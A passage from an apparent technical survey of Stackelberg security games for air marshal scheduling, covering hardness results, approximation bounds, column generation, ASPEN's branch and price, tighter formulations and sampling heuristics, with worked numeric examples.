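Korzhyk and colleagues use the exact cover problem to show that schedules of three targets make the game hard to solve. The problem is to decide, given a collection of three-element sets, whether some of them together contain every element exactly once. In the corresponding security game, each element is a flight, each set is a three-flight tour, and there is one marshal for every three flights. The marshals can cover every flight only if their tours never overlap, so that the tours form an exact cover. Because the marshals are identical, the difficulty comes entirely from the tours.

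Games with unlike marshals on round trips are hard for the same reason as games with identical marshals on three-flight tours. Matching algorithms can pair things up efficiently, but fitting together groups of three is NP-hard.

### The game is as hard as its best-response problem

The methods above all depend on solving the best-response problem. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proved that this problem cannot be avoided in general. For any fixed set of joint schedules that the defender can choose from, a polynomial-time method exists for all the zero-sum games with those schedules, whatever their payoffs, if and only if one exists for their best-response problem.

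A fast best-response method gives a fast solution of the game through the dual linear program. To prove the other direction, Xu starts with a method that solves games and uses it to test whether a given coverage $x$ is achievable. The test is a zero-sum game in which the defender gets 0 from an attack on an unprotected target and $1/x_t$ from an attack on a protected target $t$. Coverage of exactly $x_t$ is then worth 1 at every target, so the defender can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if some lottery covers every target at least that well. (Targets with $x_t=0$ get slightly different payoffs.)

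In the four-flight example, the best even coverage is 0.75. A test of whether 0.8 is achievable sets the payoff for a protected flight to $1/0.8=1.25$. The best rota guarantees only $0.75\times1.25\approx0.94$, less than the 1 that coverage of 0.8 would guarantee, so 0.8 is not achievable. An earlier theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver implies that a fast test of this kind gives a fast way to find the achievable coverage with the highest total weight, which solves the best-response problem.

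The result lets researchers classify a security game by looking at its best-response problem alone. Xu gives several examples:

| Defender's task | Best-response problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Put identical guards at any single targets, such as airport checkpoints | Pick the largest weights | Polynomial |
| Give each guard one target from its own list | Weighted matching of guards to targets | Polynomial |
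| Route patrol boats through places over time, such as alongside moving ferries | Cheapest flow through a network | Polynomial |
| Assign air marshals to tours of three or more flights | Maximum weighted coverage | NP-hard |
| Assign airline passengers to teams of screening devices | Packing | NP-hard |

Xu extends the equivalence to strong Stackelberg equilibria in games that are not zero-sum, and to the Nash equilibria that are best and worst for the defender. The Stackelberg result holds if guards can cover part of a schedule. If they have to complete whole schedules, the best-response method must also handle negative weights. For example, suppose one joint schedule covers every target, and many others leave out target $k$. If no weight is negative, the first is always a best response, so finding one is trivial. But a defender who would rather have the attacker choose $k$ may need a joint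 schedule that covers everything except $k$, and deciding whether one exists can be as hard as exact cover.

The equivalence is about all possible payoffs, so games with special payoffs can be easier. In one of Xu's examples, the targets are the roads between every pair of junctions, and a guard at a junction covers every road that meets there. If the roads all have the same value, the defender can place the guards at junctions chosen at random. With ten junctions and three guards, each of the 45 roads is covered with probability 24/45. Finding the best response is NP-hard for arbitrary weights, but the defender doesn't need to find it in this case.

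The equivalence also fails when identical guards face several possible types of attacker. Conitzer reports that this game is NP-hard, even though the best response is still to pick the largest weights. With a single type of attacker, one linear program per target is enough, but ten types choosing among 100 targets can pick $10^{20}$ combinations of targets. Korzhyk proves that finding the best commitment is also NP-hard when a single attacker strikes several targets at once.

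### Can a fast method get close to the best schedule?

Even finding an approximately optimal defender strategy can be hard. An algorithm approximates a problem within a factor $r$ if its result is always worth at least $1/r$ of the best possible. Sinha and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum air marshal games can guarantee a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$, where $n$ grows with the number of tours. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 500, which would be a very weak guarantee.

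The problem is hard even when any marshal can fly any tour, because marshals must fly whole tours and each flight can have at most one marshal. The proof starts from the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. Each point becomes a tour, and each connection becomes a flight that two tours share. Marshals can fly two tours on the same day only if their points are not connected.

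The size of the factor depends on how the proof sets payoffs. Each game has $2n$ valuable flights and $2n-k$ marshals. If the network has $k$ points with no connections between them, the marshals can cover every valuable flight, because $k$ of the tours cover two each. Otherwise the marshals can take turns guarding single flights, which gives each flight coverage of $1-k/2n$, or at least half, since $k$ is at most $n$. The proof sets the payoffs so that this rota is worth 0 and full coverage is worth $k$, which makes the ratio infinite. If an attack on an unprotected flight were worth 0 instead, the rota would be within a factor of 2 of the best.

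The conclusion holds without this choice of scale. Suppose each tour has one valuable flight of its own, and tours that conflict share a flight that doesn't interest the attacker. Covering the valuable flights evenly then means dividing the days among groups of tours that don't conflict. This is a version of graph colouring, which is about equally hard to approximate.

Both constructions need very long tours, because a tour includes a separate flight for every other tour it conflicts with. Real tours are short, and for short tours a greedy method approximates the best response with a guarantee. It repeatedly picks the most valuable assignment of a free marshal to a tour that doesn't overlap with the earlier choices. If tours have at most $L$ flights, each choice rules out at most $L+1$ assignments in the best joint schedule, one for each flight and one for the marshal. None of these is worth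 more than the greedy choice, so the greedy schedule is worth at least $1/(L+1)$ of the best one. For round trips with two flights, it is worth at least one third.

The guarantee is better if marshals may share flights or fly part of a tour. As Xu notes, the best-response problem is then maximum weighted coverage, where the goal is to choose tours that maximize the total weight of the flights covered at least once.

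Suppose $m$ identical marshals choose tours one at a time, each taking the tour that adds the most weight. The best joint schedule has at most $m$ tours, so at least one of them would close at least $1/m$ of the gap between the current total and the best total. Each marshal's choice closes at least as much, so after $m$ choices at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of the gap remains, which is always less than 37%. This greedy method therefore gets at least 63% of the best total. With two marshals it gets at least 75%, and in the earlier example with weights 2, 3, 3 and 2 it gets 80%.

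If the marshals are unlike, the greedy method guarantees at least half of the best possible total. Each marshal's choice adds at least as much as that marshal's tour in the best schedule would have added at that point, so the best total can't be more than twice the greedy one. Sometimes the method gets only half. Suppose A can cover flight 1 or flight 2, which are equally valuable, and B can cover only flight 1. If A goes first and picks flight 1, B can add nothing and flight 2 stays unprotected, while the best schedule covers both flights.

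These guarantees carry over to the whole game if it is zero-sum and none of the defender's payoffs is negative. The defender simulates many rounds in which the attacker puts more weight on flights that earlier rounds covered badly, and the defender responds with the greedy method. The best response to any weights is worth at least as much as the defender's optimal guarantee in the game, so a response at least half as good earns at least half of that guarantee. By standard results on repeated play, a defender who draws each day's joint schedule at random from the simulated rounds is guaranteed almost half of the optimal guarantee, and the shortfall shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

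## How can the exact optimum be computed?

Exact methods avoid ERASER-C's errors by going back to lotteries over complete joint schedules. With 1,000 tours and 10 marshals, there can be about $2.6\times10^{23}$ joint schedules, far too many for one linear program, but an optimal lottery can be built from a tiny fraction of them. Column generation finds the useful ones by solving the program with a few joint schedules and adding another only when it improves the result. The method is named for the table of numbers that describes a linear program, where each joint schedule is one column.

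### Column generation on four flights

In the four-flight example that ERASER-C gets wrong, Marshal A can fly {1, 3} or {2, 4} and Marshal B can fly {1, 4} or {2, 3}. Suppose that marshals may share a flight, that the defender loses 1 if the attacked flight has no marshal and nothing otherwise, and that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If $x_j$ is the probability of joint schedule $j$, the full program is

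$$\min\ q\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\,\text{leaves}\,t\,\text{open}} x_j\le q\ \text{ for every flight } t,\qquad \sum_j x_j=1,\qquad x_j\ge 0.$$

Column generation alternates between two smaller problems. The restricted master program is the program above with only the joint schedules found so far. Solving it also gives a dual value for each flight. In a zero-sum game, these values are the probabilities with which the attacker should strike each flight if the defender has only those joint schedules. The pricing problem is the best-response problem with these probabilities as weights, and its solution is the joint schedule that covers as much of the attacker's probability as possible. If the defender's expected loss from playing that schedule against these probabilities is less than the current $q$, the schedule is added to the master program; otherwise the method stops.

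Suppose the list starts with one joint schedule, A on {1, 3} and B on {1, 4}, which leaves flight 2 open:

| Round | Flights left open by the schedules in the list | Loss $q$ | Attacker's weights on flights 1 to 4 | Best response | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | A {1, 3}, B {2, 3} | 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 | A {2, 4}, B {1, 4} | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A {2, 4}, B {2, 3} | 0 |
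| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 each | nothing better | 1/4 |

In round 1 the attacker strikes flight 2 and the defender loses 1. Several joint schedules cover flight 2, and the one in the table leaves flight 4 open. Using the two joint schedules equally halves the loss, and the attacker now splits the attack between flights 2 and 4. The best response to this attack covers both flights and leaves flight 3 open. After one more joint schedule is added, the defender uses all four equally, and the attacker strikes each flight with probability 1/4. Any joint schedule covers at most three flights, so each one loses at least 1/4 against this attacker.

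A lottery is a weighted average of joint schedules, so no lottery can lose less than 1/4 either. This proves the answer is optimal for the full program without checking every missing joint schedule. In a larger game, the method would usually reach this point with only a tiny fraction of the joint schedules on the list.

Each round also gives an upper and a lower limit on the optimal loss. The loss in the restricted program is the upper limit, because the defender can already achieve it, and the best response's loss is the lower limit. *The Price of Covertness* (2026) uses the same two limits for a zero-sum game in which a vehicle chooses a route and a defender allocates sensors. The gap between the limits is the most that a longer run could reduce the loss, which is useful to anyone who stops early, as the operators of the air marshal software did in 2018. The gap can be wide. After round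 3, the limits are 1/3 and 0, and the true value is 1/4. The lower limit also requires an exact best response, because finding a good joint schedule doesn't rule out a better one.

Column generation always finishes, because there are finitely many joint schedules and every round adds a new one, but it may take very many rounds. Each round also requires solving a pricing problem that can be NP-hard. No exact method can avoid this difficulty in general, because solving the game is as hard as solving its best-response problem. However, the pricing problem has only one unknown for each pair of a tour and a marshal type, so integer-programming software can often solve it.

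With a single attack, the attacker has only $n$ options, so the program can list them all. If the attacker also has too many options to list, the solver can use the double-oracle method, which adds best responses for both players in turn. *Modelling Network Resilience* (Gutowski, Junosza-Szaniawski and colleagues, 2026) studies this method for a game in which an operator places controllers in a telecommunication network and an attacker removes several nodes. It proves that the best-response problems in the randomized game are NP-complete.

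### One linear program, or one for each target

As with identical guards, a zero-sum game needs only one master program, because the attacker's best targets are all equally bad for the defender. In other games the defender solves a separate program for each target $t^*$ that the attacker might strike. Each program has an unknown for every joint schedule, so it needs column generation.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the test for a new joint schedule in a convenient form. In the notation used here, the score of joint schedule $j$ is

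$$F(j)=U_d(t^*,j)+\sum_{t\ne t^*}\eta_t\,\big[U_a(t^*,j)-U_a(t,j)\big],$$

where $U_d(t,j)$ and $U_a(t,j)$ are the payoffs from an attack on $t$ when the defender uses $j$. The number $\eta_t\ge0$ is the dual value of the constraint that keeps $t$ from being more attractive than $t^*$. A joint schedule is worth adding if its score is higher than the defender's payoff in the current restricted program. The difference is its reduced cost, the rate at which the payoff rises as probability moves to that joint schedule.

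For example, in the earlier game with one guard and two schedules, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the attacker gets 5 from target 1 if it is uncovered and 2 if it is covered. For target 2, these payoffs are 4 and 3. The defender gets 9 from an attack on target 1 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. Suppose the program for $t^*=1$ starts with only {3, 4}. The attacker already prefers target 1, so $\eta_2=0$, and the defender gets 9. The schedule {1, 2} scores 10, which is more than 9, so it joins the list.

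The restricted program now uses {1, 2} half the time, the most it can without making target 2 more attractive than target 1. The defender gets 9.5, and $\eta_2$ rises to 0.5. The schedule {1, 2} scores $10+0.5\times(2-3)=9.5$, {3, 4} scores $9+0.5\times(5-4)=9.5$, and an idle guard also scores 9.5. Nothing scores higher, so 9.5 is the most the defender can get when target 1 is attacked.

Starting with {1, 2} instead would leave the restricted program with no solution, although the full program has one. If the guard always covers {1, 2}, the attacker gets 2 from target 1 and 3 from target 2, and so never strikes target 1. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues handle this with Farkas pricing, which drops the defender's payoff from the score and searches for a joint schedule that makes $t^*$ more attractive relative to the other targets, as {3, 4} does here. In their tests, Farkas pricing slowed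 the solver down, and they got better results by starting with more joint schedules.

### How ASPEN finds the next joint schedule

The method that brought these ideas to air marshals is ASPEN (Accelerated SPARS Engine). Jain and colleagues introduced it in the 2010 paper that contains the five-flight ring. SPARS is their name for security problems with arbitrary schedules. ASPEN combines column generation with a search over the attacked target, a combination known as branch and price. Its master program keeps ERASER's constraints on the two players' payoffs but takes coverage from the lottery:

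$$c_t=\sum_j P_{jt}\,x_j,\qquad \sum_j x_j=1,$$

where $P_{jt}$ is 1 if joint schedule $j$ covers flight $t$ and 0 otherwise. Any coverage it returns is therefore implementable, and the $x_j$ are the lottery the service should use.

The score of a joint schedule splits into a constant and a weight for each flight it covers. Jain and colleagues use this to draw the pricing problem as a network:

- Each resource type has a source, which sends out one unit of flow for every marshal of that type.
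- Each tour that the type can fly is a path from the source to a common sink.
- Each flight on the tour is a link on that path, with a capacity of 1 and a cost that is lower the more the flight's coverage is worth.
- A free extra path takes the marshals who stay at home.

One unit of flow along a path means that one marshal flies that tour, and the minimum-cost flow gives the joint schedule with the highest score. Fast algorithms can find this flow in ordinary networks. If all the capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow consists of whole units, so a solver never has to divide a marshal between tours.

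However, ASPEN's network also allows at most one marshal on each flight. A flight that appears in four tours has a separate link on each of the four paths, and the total flow on those links cannot exceed 1. This limit connects otherwise independent paths, so the guarantee of whole units no longer holds.

For example, suppose covering each flight in the ring of five is worth 1. Sending half a unit of flow along every path satisfies the rule and scores 5, but whole marshals can cover only four flights. A solver that accepted the half units would make the same error as ERASER-C.

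The paper describes the pricing problem as a minimum-cost network flow problem and equates every feasible flow with a joint schedule, but this holds only for integer flows. Pricing therefore needs an explicit integer constraint, which makes it an integer program that can take exponential time in the worst case. If an ordinary flow algorithm were enough, it would solve NP-hard games in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

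If marshals may share flights, as in the four-flight example, the rule no longer applies, but the network would count a flight's weight twice when two marshals are on board. The pricing problem then needs a yes-or-no variable for each flight to record whether anyone covers it.

Column generation can be adapted to other defence problems by changing the pricing problem and keeping the rest of the method largely the same. *Security Games with Protection Externalities* (2015) uses it for guards who also protect neighbouring targets, with a new integer program for finding the best response. In *MLN-EIGS* (2026), a team of police units tries to intercept an attacker escaping through a road network. A joint schedule is one patrol route for each unit, and the defender again solves a restricted master program.

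### Skipping most of the targets

ASPEN avoids solving the program for every possible target. It picks one target and splits the problem into two branches, one where the attacker strikes that target and one where the attacker strikes another. Column generation solves the first branch and gives a payoff the defender can achieve. For the second branch, ASPEN needs only an upper bound on the defender's payoff. If the payoff already found is at least that high, the search ends.

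The usual way to get such a limit is to let the binary variables $a_t$ take fractional values, but this works badly here because ERASER's constraints contain a large constant $Z$. With 100 targets, each $a_t$ can be 0.01, which gives each constraint a slack of $0.99Z$, so the constraints restrict almost nothing.

ASPEN instead solves a simplified game, ORIGAMI-S, once at the start. ORIGAMI-S ignores which flights belong together in a tour, so the defender can spread coverage much more freely. It keeps a limit on the marshals of each type and caps total coverage at the number of marshals times the length of the longest tour. It minimizes the attacker's best payoff within these limits.

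Call that lowest payoff $k$. Real marshals have less freedom than the simplified ones, so a real attacker always gets at least $k$. If the attacker strikes target $t$, the coverage of $t$ can't exceed the amount that would reduce the attacker's payoff there to $k$. This limit caps the defender's payoff from an attack on $t$. The attacker will never choose a target that is worth less than $k$ to them even when unguarded, so ASPEN can discard it.

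In the game with one guard and two schedules, $k=3$, because target 2 is worth 3 to the attacker even when it is always guarded. Target 1 is worth 3 when its coverage is 2/3, so an attack there can give the defender at most 9.67. An attack on target 2 can give the defender at most −2. ASPEN starts with target 1 and finds the true payoff of 9.5. Since this is more than −2, it doesn't need to solve the program for target 2.

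These bounds work badly on the five-flight ring. Three marshals on two-flight tours have enough total coverage for six flights, so ORIGAMI-S finds that all five could be fully protected, which would be worth 1 to the defender. The true optimum covers each flight 80% of the time and is worth $0.8\times1+0.2\times(-5)=-0.2$. All five targets have the same upper bound of 1, which is above this value, so solving one target's program never rules out another target, and ASPEN has to solve all five.

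### How fast is ASPEN?

Jain and colleagues tested ASPEN on random air marshal games with one outbound and one return flight per tour. They generated 15 games for each setting and stopped any run after 30 minutes. One rival was ERASER-C, and the other was plain branch and price without ORIGAMI-S. ERASER-C returns only coverage, so they added a column generation step that finds the lottery closest to that coverage, and they included its time. For games with 200 flights and 600 tours, the methods generated these numbers of joint schedules:

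| Marshals | ASPEN | ERASER-C with the added step | Plain branch and price, within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 126 | 204 | 1,532 |
| 20 | 214 | 308 | 1,679 |
| 30 | 263 | 314 | 1,976 |
| 40 | 227 | 508 | 1,510 |
| 50 | 327 | 426 | 1,393 |

ASPEN was the fastest of the three, in some cases six times faster than ERASER-C. The team had not expected it to beat a program designed for exactly these games, and attributed the result to the smaller number of joint schedules. Some of ERASER-C's time went into turning coverage into a lottery, which is necessary for flying the schedule but not for finding the coverage alone. The counts for plain branch and price include only what it had generated by the time limit, so they may understate the work it needed to finish.

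For longer tours there was nothing to compare ASPEN with, because ERASER-C can be wrong and the other exact methods could not handle games of this size. The team used 200 flights, 1,000 tours and averages over 10 games:

| Marshals | 3 flights per tour | 4 flights per tour | 5 flights per tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 456 | 518 | 658 |
| 10 | 510 | 733 | 941 |
| 15 | 649 | 920 | 1,092 |
| 20 | 937 | 1,114 | 1,124 |

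Even in the largest of these games, about 1,100 joint schedules were enough to prove the answer optimal, but the running times were long. The runtime charts for these longer tours extend to 8,000 seconds (more than two hours) as the number of marshals or flights grows, and to 25,000 seconds (almost seven hours) as the number of tours approaches 2,000. The longest tours made the games harder, and real domestic schedules are far larger.

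All these games had random payoffs, which may make column generation look better than it is. Krever and colleagues prove that in random leader-follower games with general payoffs, the leader can get close to the optimum by randomizing over a number of actions that grows only with the logarithm of the number available. If a mixture of few joint schedules is nearly optimal, column generation, which adds joint schedules one at a time, has an advantage it might not have with realistic flight values.

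The number of marshals also affects the difficulty. Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe (2012), in *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games*, divide the defender's resources by the number beyond which adding more would not help. Games are hardest when this ratio is about 0.5. The paper also reports a sharp change at that ratio in the probability that a related yes-or-no problem has a solution, and the pattern held across different kinds of security game. Air marshals, who probably cover only a few per cent of flights, would be well below that ratio. This makes their problem easier than its size suggests, but we can learn little from tests with few marshals per flight about a defender who can protect half of the targets.

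### Doing without the search tree

The search over targets exists only because of the yes-or-no unknowns. Lagos, Ordóñez and Labbé (2017), in *A Branch and Price Algorithm for a Stackelberg Security Game*, remove it with a different program, in which the unknown $z_{jt}$ is the probability that the defender uses joint schedule $j$ and the attacker strikes target $t$. For every pair of targets $t$ and $t'$, the program requires

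$$\sum_j \big[U_a(t,j)-U_a(t',j)\big]\,z_{jt}\ge0.$$

This condition contains no large constant. For each target, the numbers $z_{jt}$ are a scaled copy of the lottery in that target's own linear program. The total payoff is therefore a weighted average of the separate programs' payoffs and can't exceed the largest of them. Putting all the weight on the best target is optimal, so the program never needs to branch. With several possible types of attacker, this argument fails because the defender must use the same lottery against all of them, and branching may be necessary again.

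The drawback is the program's size, because every new joint schedule adds one unknown for each target. With 70 targets and 482 joint schedules, the average for one setting, the program has almost 34,000 of these unknowns.

Lagos and colleagues compared the program with an older, ASPEN-type method on 500 random games. They call the older method ERASER-C, but it works with joint schedules and is not the 2009 program of the same name that returns impossible coverage. A typical game had 70 targets, five guards and 600 possible patrols, and the time limit was two hours.

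| Method | Games solved | Average nodes in the search tree |
|---|---|---|
| ASPEN-type method | 94.2% | 138 |
| New program | 87.6% | 1 |
| New program, greedy pricing first | 85.4% | 1 |
| New program, smoothed dual values | 86.4% | 1 |

The older method solved more games because each of its linear programs is easier, but the new one was up to about five times faster when there were many guards. The paper describes an ordinary tree search without ORIGAMI-S for both methods, so ASPEN itself might have done better than the method in the table.

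Two shortcuts, greedy pricing and smoothing, did not help much. Greedy pricing adds any improving joint schedule that a quick method can find and solves the full pricing problem only when the quick method fails. Smoothing averages the current dual values with earlier ones, because dual values can swing widely between rounds and lead to useless joint schedules. In one game shown in the paper, smoothing cut the number of rounds from about 50 to 45, but it did not save much time overall. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues also found no significant benefit from smoothing.

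### Tighter constraints

Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues kept the yes-or-no unknowns but replaced the large constant. Their paper appeared in its published form as *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* (2025). A valid inequality is a constraint that every real solution satisfies but some of the misleading fractional ones do not. For the defender's payoff $d$, theirs is

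$$d\le U_d(t,c)+\sum_{t'\ne t}\big[U_d^c(t')-U_d^u(t)\big]\,a_{t'}\quad\text{for every target } t.$$

If the attacker strikes $t'$, the defender gets at most $U_d^c(t')$, while an attack on $t$ would have given the defender at least $U_d^u(t)$. So $d$ can exceed the payoff at $t$ by at most the amount in the bracket. ERASER uses one constant for all the other targets, whereas this version uses a separate constant for each.

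The difference can be large. In the game with one guard, an attack on target 1 is worth 9 or 10 to the defender and an attack on target 2 is worth −3 or −2. If we consider only these two targets, the smallest safe constant for target 1's constraint is $10-9=1$, which allows $d$ to be up to 1 higher than the payoff at target 1 when the attack is on target 2. The new bracket is $-2-9=-11$, which forces $d$ to be at least 11 lower than that payoff.

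The inequalities were tested on games with 20 to 40 targets and two to six types of attacker, in which each target has a protection cost and the defender has a fixed budget. Within a one-hour limit, the improved program solved about 98% of the games and the standard one roughly 90%. On games solved within the limit, the improved program took 18.7% as long as the standard one and generated about half as many columns. The tests covered several types of attacker, where branching is hard to avoid, but no tours or unlike guards, so it is an open question whether the inequalities would speed up air marshal scheduling as much.

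When a compact program is known to be exact, the solver can compute the coverage first and then use column generation to recover the lottery over joint schedules in polynomial time. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues showed this in their earlier work on perfect formulations.

### Which optimal lottery?

Column generation stops at one optimal lottery, but games with schedules often have many. These lotteries all give the defender the same payoff if the attacker chooses the target the model predicts, but their payoffs can differ if the attacker chooses another. *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives a zero-sum example with one guard, whose possible schedules are {1, 3}, {2} and {3}. The defender loses 3 if the attacker hits target 1 or 2 when it is uncovered, and 6 if the attacker hits target 3 when it is uncovered.

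| Probabilities of {1, 3}, {2} and {3} | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Expected loss at targets 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 2, 2 |

Both lotteries are optimal, with a loss of 2. The one in the lower row also halves the loss at target 1 without raising it at the other targets, because {1, 3} covers target 3 just as {3} does, and also covers target 1. It would therefore reduce the damage from an attacker who can't strike targets 2 or 3.

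Wang and colleagues look for the lottery that does best if the attacker has to fall back on a next-best target, then on the one after that, and so on. In a zero-sum game, some targets are tied for the attacker's first choice in every optimal lottery. The method finds them by testing whether the defender can make a target slightly less attractive without lowering the defender's own payoff. It then fixes the coverage of these targets and repeats with the others. This takes at most on the order of $n^3$ linear programs, each of which may need column generation. In their experiments, the number grew more like $n^2$.

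Games that are not zero-sum are harder to handle because different optimal lotteries can have quite different sets of tied targets. Removing wasteful schedules doesn't work either. In one example, a guard who can take {3, 4, 5} should sometimes take only {3, 4}. An attacker who can't strike targets 3 and 4 will then choose the open target 5 over target 2, where an attack would hurt the defender more.

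On 100 random games with two guards, the refined lottery raised the defender's payoff by 10% to 40% when the attacker could not strike its first-choice target. The percentages depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale, as they did for IRIS, and the games had only 10 or 20 targets. The refinement requires extra computation but no extra guards, and it does not change the payoff against the predicted attack.

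### Attackers who hedge

Solving one program per target is correct only if some single target is always at least as good for the attacker as any mixture of targets. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, shows that this can fail when the attacker dislikes risk. Suppose target 1 is worth 1 in good weather and 0 in bad weather, target 2 is worth the reverse, and good and bad weather are equally likely. In Sinha's model, the attacker averages over the choice of target before judging the remaining risk, so picking each target with probability 1/2 is worth 0.5 in any weather. This attacker strictly prefers the mixture to a gamble between 0 and 1 on either target alone, but none of the single-target programs includes the mixture.

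Sinha proves that even approximating the optimal commitment is NP-hard in this setting, and uses nonlinear optimization instead of a set of linear programs. In tests on synthetic security games with a one-hour time limit, an exact nonlinear program and a gradient method gave the defender similar payoffs in small and medium games, and neither was consistently better in the largest. With data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the best patrols changed accordingly.

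## How good are fast approximate schedules?

An exact solver spends most of its time searching for joint schedules that improve the defender's lottery. Sinha and colleagues skip that search for zero-sum air marshal games. They compute coverage first, as ERASER-C does, then draw assignments from it and leave marshals unassigned when two are drawn for the same flight. This takes seconds, but the resulting lottery can be worse than the optimal one.

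### Draw and repair

The method starts with a linear program much like ERASER-C's, which gives each marshal a probability of flying each tour. Because the game is zero-sum, the program maximizes a single number $z$, the defender's expected payoff from an attack on the flight where an attack hurts most. Marshals must fly whole tours, and no flight may have two of them, so $z$ is an upper bound on what any schedule can achieve. The method then builds a lottery in four steps:

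1. Each marshal draws one tour, or a day at home, from their own probabilities. This is comb sampling with a separate comb for each marshal.
2. If some flights have more than one marshal, the method starts with the most overbooked one. It looks for a tour on which every flight is overbooked and takes a marshal off it. If there is no such tour, it picks at random among the tours that include the flight.
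3. It continues until no flight has more than one marshal.
4. It repeats the whole draw 1,000 times and gives each resulting joint schedule a probability of 1/1,000.

The preference in step 2 matters in the ring of five flights, where the tours are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {1, 5}. Suppose three marshals draw {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, so that flights 2 and 3 each have two marshals. The method removes the marshal on {2, 3}, which leaves one marshal on each of flights 1 to 4. If it removed the marshal on {1, 2} first, flight 3 would still have two marshals, so it would have to remove another and only two flights would be protected.

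### Where the payoff goes

Suppose marshal A can fly {1, 2} or {3, 4}, marshal B can fly {3, 4} or {5, 6}, and an attack costs the defender 1 if a marshal is on board and 10 if not. The program covers every flight two-thirds of the time, which is worth −4. To do this, A flies {1, 2} with probability 2/3 and {3, 4} with probability 1/3, while B flies {5, 6} with probability 2/3 and {3, 4} with probability 1/3. The marshals draw separately, which gives four possible results:

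| A draws | B draws | Probability | Flights covered after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | {3, 4} | 2/9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| {1, 2} | {5, 6} | 4/9 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| {3, 4} | {5, 6} | 2/9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| {3, 4} | {3, 4} | 1/9 | 3, 4 |

In the last row, one marshal has no tour, although one is available. Flights 3 and 4 have coverage of 5/9, and an attack on either is worth −5.

The defender could have had a better lottery with the same assignments. Using each of the first three rows a third of the time covers every flight two-thirds of the time and gives the full −4. The defender could find these weights by solving column generation's restricted master program over the joint schedules already drawn. The result can't be worse for the defender than the equal weights Sinha and colleagues use, since equal weights are one of the program's options.

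The lottery can also fall short of the bound because no schedule can reach the bound. In the four-flight example, the program gives full coverage, worth −1 with these payoffs. But every draw puts both marshals on a shared flight, so one goes home and the other covers two flights. Each flight therefore has a marshal half the time, which is worth −5.5. No rota does better under the strict rules, so the method has found the optimum even though its value is 4.5 below the bound.

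### The guarantee

Sinha and colleagues prove that each flight keeps at least a fraction $1/(2^C k)$ of the coverage the program gave it. Here $k$ is the number of marshals, and $C$ is the largest number of other flights that share a tour with any one flight. The factor $k$ allows for other marshals drawing the same flight. The factor $2^C$ allows for a marshal being sent home because of a clash elsewhere on the tour. (The proof assumes a one-half chance of surviving each clash, which is right when two marshals meet on a flight but too generous when three do.)

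With five-flight tours, $C$ is at least 4, so for ten marshals the factor is at least 160. A flight with coverage of 0.5 in the program might then end up with only 0.003. With 1,000 random five-flight tours over 300 flights, an average flight shares a tour with about 60 others, and the factor exceeds $10^{19}$.

The proof extends this to the defender's payoff, but that step is valid only if an unprotected attack is worth at least zero to the defender. In the experiments below, every payoff is negative. A payoff 160 times worse than −7 would be −1,120, but the worst possible payoff is −10.

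A simpler repair rule has a much better guarantee. It takes the marshals in random order after the draw and sends one home only if their tour shares a flight with a tour already accepted. The program caps the total coverage of each flight at 1, so if a marshal has drawn a tour of $L$ flights, on average at most $L$ other marshals have drawn overlapping tours. The marshal flies if they come before all of these others in the order, which happens with probability at least $1/(L+1)$. Every flight therefore keeps at least a third of its coverage when tours are two-flight round trips, and at least a sixth when tours have five flights, however many marshals there are. This is compatible with the proof that marshal games are hard to approximate, because that proof needs very long tours.

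### What the tests found

The tests used random zero-sum games with ten marshals and 1,000 tours of five flights, and the results are averages over 30 games for each number of flights. The defender's payoff was −1 for an attack on a protected flight and a random whole number from −10 to −2 for an attack on an unprotected one. Sinha and colleagues don't say whether some marshals could fly tours that others couldn't, so the marshals may have been identical.

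| Flights | Exact column generation | Draw and repair | Loss against column generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | finished within an hour | seconds | 19% |
| 700 | reached the one-hour limit | seconds | between the other two |
| 900 | beyond that limit | seconds | 5% |
| 3,500 | not run | under 5 seconds | unknown |

The true loss at 900 flights is probably more than 5%. Column generation had already reached its time limit at 700 flights, so the benchmark at 900 probably came from an unfinished run and was worse than the true optimum.

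Sampling noise works in the opposite direction. With 1,000 draws, a flight that should have coverage of 0.25 will typically get between 0.22 and 0.28, and the attacker picks a flight whose coverage came out low. If a hundred flights have an unprotected payoff of −10 and coverage near 0.25, this noise alone could lower the defender's payoff by about 0.3, or roughly 4% of a payoff of −7.6. A service that made a fresh draw every day, instead of reusing a fixed list of 1,000, would avoid this loss.

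### Will the loss keep shrinking?

Sinha and colleagues expect the loss at 3,500 flights to be much lower than 5%. The preprint of the same work, *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), reports the same tests without this prediction. The prediction is probably right, but it is less impressive than it sounds because ten marshals on five-flight tours can cover at most 50 flights, whether there are 300 or 3,500. With more flights, the marshals make less difference, so the choice of scheduling method matters less too.

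The table shows how little they can achieve, assuming that the unprotected payoffs are spread evenly from −10 to −2 and that each marshal can choose any five flights. Because of the second assumption, real schedules can't do better than the third column. With no marshals, the payoff is −10.

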